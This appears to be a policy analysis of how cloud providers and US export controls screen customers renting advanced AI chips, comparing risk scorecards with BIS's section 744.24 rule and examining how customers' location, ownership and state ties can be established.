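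The same scale suggests how to weigh the other signals. If a signal is ten times as common among customers of concern as among other customers, it multiplies the odds that a customer is of concern by ten, and so it deserves one point. A signal that is equally common in both groups deserves none, however sinister it looks. If it is rarer among customers of concern, it should take points off. (Strictly, this gives the logarithm of the odds instead of the probability, but the two are almost the same when the probability is small.)

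The method assumes that the signals are independent within each group. Shell companies tend to be new and to conceal their owners, so full points for both would count some of the evidence twice. The method also needs figures for how common each signal is among customers of concern, which are hard to find in the cloud. At first, most weights would be based on judgment, as would a decision to make them all equal. ComplyAdvantage's *Changing category weightings*, a manual for another compliance product, lists 1 as the default for every weight, which makes the score a simple sum, and advises users to think carefully before changing a weight because the change affects the thresholds.

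A weight that suits one jurisdiction may not suit another. In Oracle's *B.2 Algorithm-Based Risk Assessment*, the software takes both weights and risk values from a table for the customer's jurisdiction, so two similar companies in different jurisdictions could get different scores. A cloud provider with customers in 50 countries would have to decide whether a missing company record means the same thing in each, since it may mean very little in a country without a public company register.

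Overrides handle facts that no other fact should offset. For cloud providers, a match with the Entity List would be an obvious example. Overrides can also work in the customer's favor. Oracle's software, for example, sets the watch-list risk to zero for a customer on a trusted or exempt list. Each override replaces part of the score with a fixed rule, so using many of them leaves little of the score.

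The cut-off can be based on the provider's capacity or on how much risk is tolerable. A provider with staff for 200 enhanced checks a year could rank its customers and examine the top 200. This would keep the workload manageable, but whether a customer was checked would depend on who else signed up that year. A cut-off at a fixed number of points would be more predictable for customers, but the provider would have to find enough staff to check everyone who reached it.

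### Four customers on one scorecard

An invented scorecard illustrates the effect of these choices. It gives 3 points for more than 12,000,000 TPP of compute, 3 for an ultimate parent that is in D:5 or undisclosed, 1 for a new company without a record, and 2 for model training. It subtracts 2 for a recognized low-concern workload. Customers who score 5 or more get enhanced due diligence.

Customer A is an established US drug company that rents 4,000 H100s for work the provider has not managed to classify. B is a new company in Singapore that is training a model on 1,200 H100s and has not disclosed its parent. C is an established subsidiary of a Beijing company and is training a model on 300 H100s. D is an established Shenzhen retailer that uses 1,000 H100s to run its product recommendation system. At about 15,830 TPP per chip, their totals are 63.3 million, 19.0 million, 4.7 million and 15.8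 million TPP.

| | A: US drug company | B: new Singapore firm | C: Beijing company's subsidiary | D: Shenzhen retailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 12,000,000 TPP (3) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Parent in D:5 or undisclosed (3) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| New company without a record (1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model training (2) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Low-concern workload (−2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| **Total** | **3** | **9** | **5** | **4** |
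| Enhanced checks under the score | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Enhanced checks under a compute tier at 12,000,000 TPP | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The compute tier selects three customers and the score selects two. Only B is on both lists. The score leaves out the drug company and the retailer, and it adds the Beijing company's subsidiary, which is too small for the tier.

B's result is the best argument for scoring. B gains nothing by withholding its parent's identity, because the scorecard treats an undisclosed parent like one in D:5. If B falsely named a Canadian parent and the provider believed it, B's score would fall by 3 points to 6. A score that combines several moderately informative signals can still work when a customer lies about one of them, unlike a rule that depends on the parent alone.

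The other three results are less secure. If the provider deducts 1 point instead of 2 for a low-concern workload, the total for D, the retailer, rises from 4 to 5. D then gets enhanced checks, although nothing about its business has changed. Either deduction is defensible, and the scorecard contains no evidence for choosing between them. An export controller might object to any deduction here, because D has a Chinese parent and uses more than 12,000,000 TPP, and a harmless workload this month does not change who controls the account. If the provider added an override for large customers with D:5 parents, it would check D whatever the deduction.

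A's result is worse for anyone worried about dangerous models. At peak speed, 4,000 H100s would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days, enough to meet the EU's presumption of systemic risk if they were all training one model. The provider does not know what A is using the chips for, yet A passes with 3 points. Compute can never add more than 3 points, so a US company with 100,000 chips and an unclassified workload would pass too. The scorecard adds points for missing ownership information but not for missing information about use. Giving 2 points for an unclassified workload would bring both companies to 5 and put them under review. Adding a point for each tenfold step above the 12,000,000 TPP line would catch only the larger company, which is about 130 times over the line and would gain 2 points. A is about five times over the line and would gain none.

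All 5 of C's points come from its parent and its training run, so the subsidiary would score the same with a single chip. A student project at a Beijing company's overseas office could therefore get the same scrutiny as a 300-chip cluster. Egan and Heim, who thought a Chinese company's use of a few advanced chips was no strategic threat, would call that a waste. The problem is that the scorecard adds capped points. If it multiplied harm by likelihood, a tiny amount of compute would keep the score low however suspicious the owner, but in a sum it only adds no points. Applying the scorecard only to customers with at least 100 chips would exempt the student and keep C. It would also exempt every hacker on a free trial, so a provider looking for hackers would need a second scorecard without the minimum.

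## The case for fixed rules that combine several conditions

The Shenzhen retailer scored 4 or 5 points on the scorecard, depending on a deduction that nobody could show to be right. A government can end that kind of argument by choosing the signals itself, combining them into one rule and publishing it.

Egan and Heim's proposed license requirement was a narrow rule of this kind, since it applied only to companies on the Entity List that wanted compute above a set threshold. The United States has since adopted a much broader rule. On November 19, 2026, BIS put into force an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it, adding section 744.24 to the export regulations. The section applies based on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters rather than on a list of names, and 759 H100s are enough to cross its compute threshold.

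### Licensing the chips

Section 744.24 requires a license to send advanced chips to certain data centers, whether a supplier exports them from the United States, reexports them from one foreign country to another or transfers them within a foreign country. It does not require a license for rentals or create a tier of customers for enhanced due diligence. The company that needs the license may be a server distributor that has never met the data center's customers. The rule leaves much of the agency's 2009 opinion in place. Renting out computing capacity is still not an export in itself, but what a data center plans to do with its capacity now affects whether it can get the chips.

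The rule covers data centers "wherever located", but a US supplier that sells chips to a data center in Virginia isn't exporting them. That data center could therefore apparently rent the chips to a company in Beijing without a license under this section.

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign foundries to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers as a means of complying. They must find out whether anybody in a D:5 country or Macau owns a stake in a customer or controls it, even through other companies. This inquiry is broader than the license test. For example, a Canadian company in which a Beijing investor holds 30 percent would not ordinarily have a Chinese ultimate parent, so it would not meet the test, but the data center is still supposed to find out about the investor.

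### The conditions

A supplier needs a license under section 744.24 when all of these statements are true:

1. The items are advanced chips, or related equipment, software or technology, that the section covers.
2. They will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to certain customers.
3. Those customers, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau.
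4. The supplier knows this at the time of the transaction.
5. The customers are not using the compute for commercial recommender systems.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the fullest account of the covered items. They are the chips in control-list entry 3A090, except high-bandwidth memory, and the computers in entry 4A090 that contain those chips. Equipment that the list classifies under another heading, such as encryption, is also covered if it contains these chips. Export rules normally ignore US parts that make up a small enough share of a foreign product, but this section of the rules does not, so the chips remain controlled even when built into a foreign server.

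The compute condition measures the capacity a data center provides to the customers in question, not the operations they consume. A site with 100,000,000 TPP that rents only 5,000,000 to a Chinese company is therefore below the threshold. It takes 574 of AMD's faster MI325X chips to cross it. The threshold also applies across "linked" data centers, so an operator cannot stay below it by putting 400 H100s in each of two connected buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and digital links are enough.

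As for the customers, access can be direct or indirect. If a Malaysian reseller rents chips and passes them on to a laboratory in Shanghai, the laboratory's headquarters count. The data center's own location does not matter here, although the summary of Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, places the affected data centers in arms-embargoed nations. A site in Norway is covered if its customers meet the test. (How anyone establishes an ultimate parent is a separate problem.)

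The supplier's knowledge is the hardest condition to apply. As in the older rules, awareness of a high probability should count as knowledge. But a distributor in Taiwan and the data center it supplies may know very different things about who will rent the chips next year, and the distributor's duty depends on what it knows when it ships.

### Recommender systems

The exclusion covers commercial recommender systems, the software that online retailers and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show. According to the rule's preamble, these systems do not pose the same national security threat as other uses of advanced chips. The exclusion makes workload a legal criterion. Unlike the scorecard's 2-point deduction, it removes a qualifying customer from the license requirement altogether, regardless of any other suspicious facts.

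The preamble treats no other harmless workload this way. A Chinese hospital group that analyzes scans on 800 H100s, or a weather service that runs forecasts on them, meets the test just as a developer of language models does. The rule's stated purpose is to keep these companies from training or running advanced models, yet none of its conditions depends on whether the customer is doing either. The agency relies on licensing to handle those cases.

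The exclusion for recommendation systems can be read two ways when a customer also runs other workloads. Suppose a Chinese retailer rents 1,000 H100s and uses 700 to recommend products and 300 to train a chatbot. If the recommender's chips aren't counted, the remaining 4.7 million TPP is well below the threshold. If the exclusion covers only customers who use their whole rental for recommendations, all 15.8 million TPP counts and the supplier needs a license. The first reading fits the agency's reason better, since training a chatbot on other chips doesn't make the 700 more threatening. But it also gives the retailer a reason to describe as much of its work as possible as recommendation, and somebody would have to verify that description.

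### One customer or all of them

One important uncertainty is whether the 12,000,000 TPP limit applies to each customer with a D:5 or Macau parent, or to all such customers of a data center combined.

The preamble uses both wordings. It refers to compute for "an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of these places when it sets out the new control, but to "companies" when it deals with later changes of use and with existing services. Lawyers have also used both. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes compute for "an entity", whereas Morrison Foerster describe compute "to or for companies". The word "aggregate" does not settle which is meant, because it may mean only that the TPP of the individual chips is added up.

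The purpose of the rule does not resolve the question either. Twenty unrelated small companies cannot train a large model together, which is a reason to count each one separately, but one company could hide behind twenty small ones if they aren't counted together. If each of the twenty rents 100 H100s, each has about 1.6 million TPP, far below the threshold, while the total is about 31.7 million. The preamble's wording fits either reading, and a cautious data center would add up its customers' TPP until the agency clarifies the rule.

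How much ownership research a data center has to do depends on whether the line applies to each customer or to all of them together. A data center with 10,000 H100s can have at most 13 customers above the line at once. If the line applies to each customer, the license only requires it to look for the parents of those 13. If all the customers count together, it has to clear customers until the rest hold no more than 758 chips between them. That means clearing the renters of the other 9,242 chips, some of whom may want eight chips for an afternoon. Counting customers together therefore removes most of the benefit of using compute as a first filter.

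### After the chips arrive

A data center can buy chips to serve Canadian customers in January and rent them to a Chinese company in June. The rental involves no new export, and the supplier may not have known about it when it sold the chips. The rule therefore treats the change of use as a new transaction. If the data center starts to provide more than the threshold to customers with D:5 or Macau parent companies, its owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a license, even if that party took no part in the original sale.

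Data centers that already had such customers when BIS published the rule have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". The 90 days must cover both the application and the agency's review.

The fixed test only decides who must apply. Officials then review each application case by case, with no general presumption of approval or denial. They can consider what the customer intends to do, how large the project is and how trustworthy the parties seem, much as a provider would under a risk score. The combined rule thus shifts much of this judgment from the provider to the government, and a hospital group that fails the test may still get its chips.

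### Five countries where location is enough

The same document also contains a far simpler requirement. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the customer's compute, ownership or workload. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that chips sent to these countries have a higher-than-normal risk of being diverted to restricted parties. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

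This requirement uses location alone, with one exemption. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need the license as long as the parties meet a reporting duty, which *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly reports. A Singapore hospital that wants eight H100s must wait for its supplier to get a license, but a US company's subsidiary next door does not have to. The exemption applies only to the country requirement, so section 744.24 still applies if that subsidiary runs a data center and rents more than 12,000,000 TPP to a Beijing company.

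The country requirement is a very blunt test for suspicious customers, since nearly all hospitals, universities and banks in the five countries are presumably harmless. But it works even when ownership records are false. A front company can falsely claim a Canadian parent company, but it has more trouble hiding the country to which a supplier ships several tons of servers. The requirement also gives governments a reason to police their own data centers. The agency says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower standing in the export control system.

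### The four customers again

Section 744.24 does not cover the US drug company with 4,000 H100s, because its parent is not in Country Group D:5 or Macau. Its unclassified workload therefore doesn't matter. The Shenzhen retailer meets the parent and compute conditions but is excluded because it runs a recommender system. If it used its 1,000 H100s to train a language model instead, the data center would need a license.

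The Beijing company's subsidiary has 300 H100s, or 4.7 million TPP, which is below the threshold on its own. If the rule counts customers together, the data center would exceed the threshold once similar companies had another 459 H100s there. The subsidiary could then lose its chips because of what unrelated companies rent.

That leaves the new Singapore company, which has 1,200 H100s and will not name its parent. The scorecard treated an undisclosed parent like a Chinese one, but the rule has no such default. If the parent is in D:5 and the supplier or data center knows it, a license is required. If they do not know, the result depends on whether the company's refusal to name its parent, together with the other circumstances, makes a Chinese parent highly probable. They have to investigate in either case, but the rule is weakest when the investigation ends without an answer. If the data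 center is also in Singapore, its next shipment of chips probably needs a license anyway under the country requirement.

### What a published test offers

The main advantage of fixed rules is that they are predictable. Apart from the doubt about adding customers together, a data center and its customer can both work out whether a rental will require a license before they sign a contract. Nobody has to guess how many points a provider gives for a new company or an odd address, and a provider cannot suddenly change the weights.

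A common standard also gives providers less reason to be lenient. If providers write their own scores, a customer flagged by one can look for another with a higher cut-off. Under a legal test, two providers with the same facts should reach the same answer, so the stricter one does not lose business by applying the rule properly. This works only where the rule applies, which excludes data centers full of Huawei chips that contain no US technology.

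Publishing a rule also makes someone answerable for its choice of signals. Companies that think 12,000,000 TPP is too low can tell the agency so, and Congress can ask why recommender systems are exempt and hospitals are not. Responsibility is less clear than usual here, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must now explain what "an entity" means but may not have chosen the words. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council ordered the rule and wrote it. Stan quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

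### Objections

Critics can fairly say that the rule does not cover anything below its threshold. At peak speed, 758 H100s perform 10²⁵ operations in about five months, enough to meet the EU's presumption of systemic risk, and no supplier would need a license. A company could also rent 700 chips from each of five unconnected providers. Defenders can reply that training works badly across separate sites, that the provision on linked data centers covers a single operator who divides a cluster, and that some threshold is needed to leave small customers alone. This reply is fairly good for training. It is much weaker for running a finished model, which the agency also wants to prevent, because a company can run independent copies in five places and lose almost nothing.

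A second complaint is that the rule addresses only one of the threats for which people want customer checks. It does not cover a US start-up that trains a model for cyberattacks, or a hacker who rents an ordinary server. An export control is meant for one kind of threat, and lawmakers can write other rules for the rest, which avoids the confusion of a single score for three kinds of culprit. But a provider that treated compliance with section 744.24 as its whole program of customer checks would have no reason to ask the drug company what its 4,000 chips are for.

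Operators can object that the knowledge condition is vague, since an official may judge with hindsight that the signs of a "high probability" were clear. Supporters of strict enforcement can object that it rewards customers who lie well, since a supplier who makes reasonable inquiries and believes the answers has no knowledge. But removing the condition would make suppliers liable for deceptions they could not have discovered, and many might then refuse every customer with an unfamiliar name. The duty of due diligence is a sensible compromise, though it would be easier to follow if it came with a list of sufficient steps. Without one, officials keep some of the discretion that a fixed rule is supposed to remove, because they decide what counts as "knowledge".

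The dispute over existing data centers is about the legal status of earlier deployments that customers headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country used remotely. Morrison Foerster writes that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about this. The disagreement may come partly from the word "for" in the older controls. Since November 17, 2023, suppliers have needed a license for advanced chips that are "for" companies with such headquarters, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that this includes their subsidiaries elsewhere. If a chip in a Malaysian data center was "for" the Chinese company that rented it, somebody may have needed a license years ago, but the 2009 opinion suggests that nobody did if the chip was for its Malaysian owner.

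On May 31, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reaffirmed the 2023 requirement but told "bona fide operators" of data centers who otherwise followed the export rules that they did not have to stop what they were doing. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* describes this as offering "some comfort" but puts a question mark after "safe harbor". Operators can now also cite the November preamble, which calls the new control a "logical extension of existing controls", and argue that an extension would hardly be necessary if the existing controls had already covered ordinary rentals. The government can answer that the 90-day period gives these operators a lawful way to continue, and that a dispute about old contracts is no reason to reject the test for new ones. Both points are reasonable, but they leave unclear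 whether an operator broke the law in 2025.

### Early reactions

Before the rule came out, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department push back on criticism. Lawyers had expected some of the rule, but Morrison Foerster says other parts were unexpected and will have major implications for a broad set of industries. The firm urges data center operators, cloud providers and chip companies to consider raising concerns with the agency, directly or through trade associations. It lists the threshold and the way the rule adds up compute as key subjects for comment. Companies with several sites may want to serve customers with D:5 or Macau parents from separate facilities, to keep their compute apart from that of other customers.

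The comment period runs until January 19, 2027, and the agency can revise the interim final rule in response. It seems most likely to clarify how the rule treats several small customers, because operators on both sides of that question need an answer.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control the rental directly instead of the shipment of chips. The act would add "remote access" to export law as a category that the government can regulate in the same way as transfers within a country, according to congress.wiki's unofficial summary, *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The law firm Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* quotes the test for using this power, which is that the use of an item "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy.

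The Remote Access Security Act would give the agency clearer legal authority over rented compute. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy think tank, argues that present controls do not clearly cover compute that a Chinese company rents through the cloud. The bill would matter most for chips inside the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says the bill aims to bring some foreign access to US-hosted compute under export control, which would help close the gap for the data center in Virginia. IAPS also thinks the Senate text, S. 3519, defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly, and recommends a broader definition.

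The bill would give the government a power but does not specify which signals would trigger it. BIS could write another combined rule, set a plain compute tier or even require a risk score. Any of these would mean more work for providers. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access*, expects them to need enhanced due diligence, customer verification and documents for each transaction. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports resistance from industry groups and foreign governments, who are wary of such broad authority over a service that crosses borders.

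An earlier version of the bill passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current version on January 12, 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026), and the Senate referred it to its Banking Committee (congress.wiki). If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

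## Whether location, ownership and state ties can be established

The scorecard and section 744.24 both depend on being able to find out where a customer's parent company has its headquarters. This takes a few minutes if a subsidiary carries its parent's name. If the customer wants to hide its parent, the provider may have little evidence beyond what the customer tells it.

### Five meanings of location

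Halden is an invented company that rents 1,000 H100s. Its Canadian founder incorporated it in Singapore, where its board meets. A subsidiary in Dublin pays the bills. Most of the engineers work in Shenzhen and connect through a virtual private network (VPN), a relay that makes their traffic appear to come from Tokyo. The chips are in a data center in Johor, Malaysia.

| Fact | Answer for Halden | How a provider can learn it | Reliability |
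|---|---|---|---|
| Billing address | Dublin | Payment details | Low, since an affiliate or agent can pay |
| Network address | Tokyo | Connection logs | Low, since a VPN costs a few dollars a month |
| Place of incorporation | Singapore | Company register | High, but customers can choose it freely |
| Headquarters | Singapore or Shenzhen | Customer's statements, staff records, visits | Moderate |
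| Where the chips are | Johor | The provider's own records | High, unless a reseller sits in between |

The 2024 IaaS proposal would have required providers to collect nearly all of this information, including every address from which the customer would use the service and the time of each access, according to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm. The firm doubted the Commerce Department's belief that many providers already had it, and said this was perhaps "a pious hope".

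Timing the connection helps a little in checking the location that a network address suggests. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a reply comes back within 5 milliseconds, the machine that sent it is at most 500 kilometers away. But that machine may be a relay for an engineer on another continent.

Export rules differ in which of these facts they use. Whoever supplies the Johor data center needs a license because the chips are going to Malaysia, whatever Halden turns out to be. Section 744.24 depends on where a company is headquartered. Under the January 2026 licensing rule for H200s (Federal Register, 2026), either a remote user's own location or its ultimate parent's headquarters can put it on the list of remote users. A US drug company's laboratory in Shanghai would go on that list, but it would not count toward the 12,000,000 TPP threshold in section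 744.24. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) draws the same distinction in a scenario about a company located in China but headquartered in the United States or an allied country.

Headquarters matter most for Halden and are the hardest of the five to establish. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) applies the headquarters test to companies wherever they operate, but it does not explain how to locate the headquarters of a company whose board is in Singapore and whose staff are in Shenzhen. US courts face a similar question when they decide which state a company belongs to. In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), the Supreme Court chose the "nerve center", the place from which senior officers direct the company, and warned lower courts not to accept a mail drop or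 a bare office as one. The case does not bind export officials, but if they followed it, Halden's headquarters would be in Singapore as long as its board really makes the decisions there, which a provider would have trouble checking.

### Four tests of ownership

| Test | Whose stake counts | Threshold | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 IaaS proposal | Individuals | At least 25 percent, or substantial control | Proposal only |
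| Affiliates Rule | Companies on certain US restricted lists | At least 50 percent combined | Suspended through January 10, 2027 |
| Justice Department data security rule | Countries of concern, and companies or people connected to them | At least 50 percent combined | In force since April 2025 |
| Ultimate-parent test | The company at the top of the chain | Headquarters in D:5 or Macau | In force |

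The 2024 proposal would require identifying the individuals behind a customer, both its 25 percent owners and anyone with substantial control over it. *Cloud Services Compliance* (Bombach, Brennan and colleagues, 2024) lists among the proposal's main ambiguities what "substantial control" means and whether 25 percent is a workable threshold.

The Entity List identifies companies by name, so a listed company can set up a subsidiary under another name and have it place the order. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the Affiliates Rule on September 30, 2025 to stop this. Lowenstein Sandler's *One Year Suspension of End-User Controls for Affiliates of Listed Entities* explains that, under the rule, a foreign company would automatically be subject to its owners' restrictions if listed companies held at least 50 percent of it, directly or indirectly, alone or together.

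The rule was in force for about six weeks before the bureau suspended it on November 10, 2025, as part of a trade deal with China. Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, a note from the law firm Skadden, pointed out that the rule would return automatically a year later unless the bureau acted, and advised companies to use the time to close "ownership visibility gaps". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule suspended through January 10, 2027, after which it returns unless the bureau extends the suspension again. Chinese buyers of advanced chips gain little from the pause, because the ultimate-parent test still applies to them. The pause matters more for subsidiaries of listed companies from countries outside D:5.

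The Justice Department's rule restricts deals that would give China, Russia and four other countries access to Americans' sensitive data in bulk. It does not control chips, but a cloud provider may have to apply it to the same customers. The rule covers a foreign company if those countries, or people and companies connected to them, together own at least 50 percent of it. It also covers any foreign company that is chartered or has its principal place of business in one of those countries.

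The May 2026 guidance states no percentage for the ultimate-parent test. In most corporate groups the ultimate parent is obvious, because each company owns all or most of the one below it.

### One shareholding under all four tests

Halden's Canadian founder, who also runs the company, owns 45 percent of it. Pelham, a holding company in the Cayman Islands, owns 40 percent, and an investment fund that belongs to the city of Shenzhen owns the remaining 15 percent. A Beijing chip designer on the Entity List owns 60 percent of Pelham, and a private investor in Vancouver owns the other 40 percent. No individual owns or controls a large part of the chip designer.

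Under the 2024 proposal, the founder is a beneficial owner. The Vancouver investor's share of Halden is 0.40 × 0.40, or 16 percent, which is too small to qualify. The provider would verify only one person, a Canadian, and its file might contain no reference to China.

Under both 50 percent rules, a company at least half owned by restricted parties is itself restricted, and its full stake in another company counts, without being multiplied by its owners' share. Pelham's full 40 percent therefore counts under the Affiliates Rule. The Shenzhen fund is not on a list, so its stake adds nothing. The total is 40 percent, so the rule would not cover Halden even if it were in force.

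The Justice Department's rule also counts the fund's stake, because the fund belongs to a Chinese city. The total comes to 40 + 15 = 55 percent, so the rule covers Halden.

The ultimate-parent test gives no clear answer for Halden. Nobody holds a majority, so Halden probably has no parent, and the result depends on where its own headquarters are. Section 744.24 does not apply if they are in Singapore, but the data center's supplier needs a license if they are in Shenzhen. Pelham and the fund could also have a private agreement to vote together, which no company register would show. Their combined 55 percent of the votes would be enough to control Halden, and the Beijing chip designer might then be its ultimate parent.

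Now suppose the chip designer sells 11 percent of Pelham to the Vancouver investor and keeps 49 percent. Pelham stops counting as restricted, and Halden's total under the Justice Department's rule drops from 55 percent to 15, so Halden no longer meets that test. The chip designer's economic share of Halden falls only from 24 percent to 19.6. The sale also gives the Vancouver investor control of Pelham's 40 percent, which makes that investor a beneficial owner of Halden under the 2024 proposal. Because the sale takes place one level above Halden, nobody there need hear about it.

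A lower threshold would make this maneuver harder, but it would also cover more passive investors. In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security set no minimum ownership stake for due diligence. Taken literally, the duty covers even one share of a listed company held by a Beijing resident. Data centers will presumably set their own practical minimum unless the agency provides one.

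### State ties without a large stake

Ownership percentages are least reliable for identifying ties to a government. China's city and provincial investment funds often take minority stakes, and they can put money into private venture funds that invest under their own names. If the Shenzhen fund had supplied 40 percent of a Luxembourg venture fund's money and the venture fund held the 15 percent stake in Halden, the Justice Department's total would exclude that stake.

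Special shares, sometimes called golden shares, give a government rights far out of proportion to its holding. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed company bought 1 percent of a ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. That stake would fall below an ownership threshold of 25 or 50 percent. The "substantial control" wording in the 2024 proposal might cover the director, but only if one seat in three counts as substantial control.

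A military contract involves no ownership, so a laboratory owned entirely by its founders can still earn most of its income from an army.

The suspended Affiliates Rule shows that ownership percentage can be a poor measure of state ties, overstating some and missing others. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* describes how the rule would treat hospitals. A hospital whose majority owner is on the US list of military end users would face restrictions even if it did nothing of military use. If the owner were equally military but unlisted, the hospital would not automatically face restrictions.

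Officials could instead decide case by case who has state ties and publish the names. DLA Piper (2026) describes a proposed procurement rule that would do this for companies selling semiconductors to the US government. The Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of Commerce, after consulting intelligence or law enforcement leaders, could determine that a company is "owned, controlled by, or otherwise connected to" a foreign government of concern. The determination would take effect when published in the Federal Register. A similar list for cloud providers would let officials use intelligence that no provider has and would give every provider the same names to check, but it would not include companies registered in the last month.

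Providers can find some state ties themselves. Researchers at Georgetown University identified several hundred AI contracts in purchasing records that Chinese military units and defense companies had published in 2020. This kind of search requires people who read Chinese and know where to look, and it finds only what the military has chosen to publish.

### What a provider can check

A provider investigating Halden would probably start with Singapore's company register, which lists the direct shareholders. It would find Pelham, a company registered in the Cayman Islands, where the public register does not show who owns a company. Singapore also requires most companies to report the people who control them, but only public authorities can search that information. The provider would have to ask Halden who owns or controls Pelham.

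Other sources of beneficial ownership data have shrunk. Several EU countries once let anyone look up a company's beneficial owners. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the rule requiring this access, on privacy grounds, and governments began to restrict searches to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists who investigate money laundering. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to its new federal database, so only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report. This made little difference to cloud providers, who had never had a right to search the database. Britain still publishes the names of people who own more than 25 percent of a company, although people can hide their ownership for a while by filing a false name.

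Commercial screening services save time by combining registers, court records and news reports, but they cannot supply a shareholder list that no register publishes. Crowell & Moring still advise chip exporters to analyze ultimate beneficial ownership across their whole customer base, wherever the customers operate. For many customers this is easy. According to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole*, the South China Morning Post reported that some Chinese AI companies had bought advanced chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, and one of the newspaper's sources put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands. A seller who checked only the delivery address would have seen a Malaysian customer, even though the customer's own website might have identified its parent company.

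When records don't establish who owns a customer, the provider can ask for an attestation, a signed statement about owners and intended use. A determined liar will sign one, but a false statement gives the provider grounds to close the account and gives prosecutors evidence of a deliberate lie. Honest customers who have never looked into their own shareholders may also learn something about them by preparing the statement. Because ownership changes, the 2024 proposal would have required contracts to oblige customers to report new beneficial owners. It would also have required providers to decide in advance what limited access a customer could have while checks were pending, and to refuse an account if they could not verify the owners. For a customer like Halden, that rule on incomplete checks could matter more than the exact percentage.

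If Halden rents from a Malaysian reseller, the original provider sees only the reseller's account. Under the 2024 proposal, a US provider would have had to give the Commerce Department a copy of a foreign reseller's identification program within ten days of a request, and drop a reseller that failed to fix known problems within 30 days. Bombach and colleagues expected providers to struggle to investigate misuse by foreign resellers, and pointed to the commercial cost of ending those contracts. The provider would check the reseller's procedures but might never see the names of the reseller's customers.

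### Megaspeed

The accusations against Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore with subsidiaries in Malaysia, concern this kind of intermediary. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) collects reporting from several larger outlets. The Wall Street Journal reported that Megaspeed had bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips and arranged nearly $12 billion in orders for top-end chips destined for Chinese companies. Politico reported accusations that Megaspeed used its subsidiaries to arrange for hundreds of thousands of advanced processors to reach China. None of these reports or accusations is a court finding.

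An order "destined for Chinese companies" could mean either of two things that the law treated very differently. Moving advanced chips into China without a license is smuggling, but renting chips in Malaysia to a Chinese company was generally lawful before November 2026 under the 2009 advisory opinion.

Reports about state ties are no more certain. The Hill reported that US officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset, while Politico reported only that they suspected it. A cloud provider's compliance department is unlikely to settle the question if national newspapers with government sources disagree about what officials believe.

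A chip seller dealing with a company of this type sees a buyer in Malaysia, a parent in Singapore and a business that clearly needs a lot of chips. The seller could identify every shareholder correctly and still not know who will use the chips, because the restricted party may be two contracts further down from the intermediary it checked. To find out, it would need the data center's list of tenants, the owners of those tenants, and some proof that the chips are still in the building, such as an inspection of serial numbers.

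US ownership on paper may not show who controls a customer either. Kenyon (2026), in *For Compliance Teams*, cites a CBS News report that Nvidia sells its most advanced chips to companies that appear to be US-owned but are controlled by Chinese entities. The November 2026 rule gives companies more reason to appear US-owned, because it exempts those with a US parent from the license requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and the other three countries.

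### What ownership predicts

If a provider has correctly established a customer's location, ownership and state ties, an export controller has nothing left to predict. A parent company in Beijing is itself the legal condition for restriction, rather than evidence that the customer is a restricted party.

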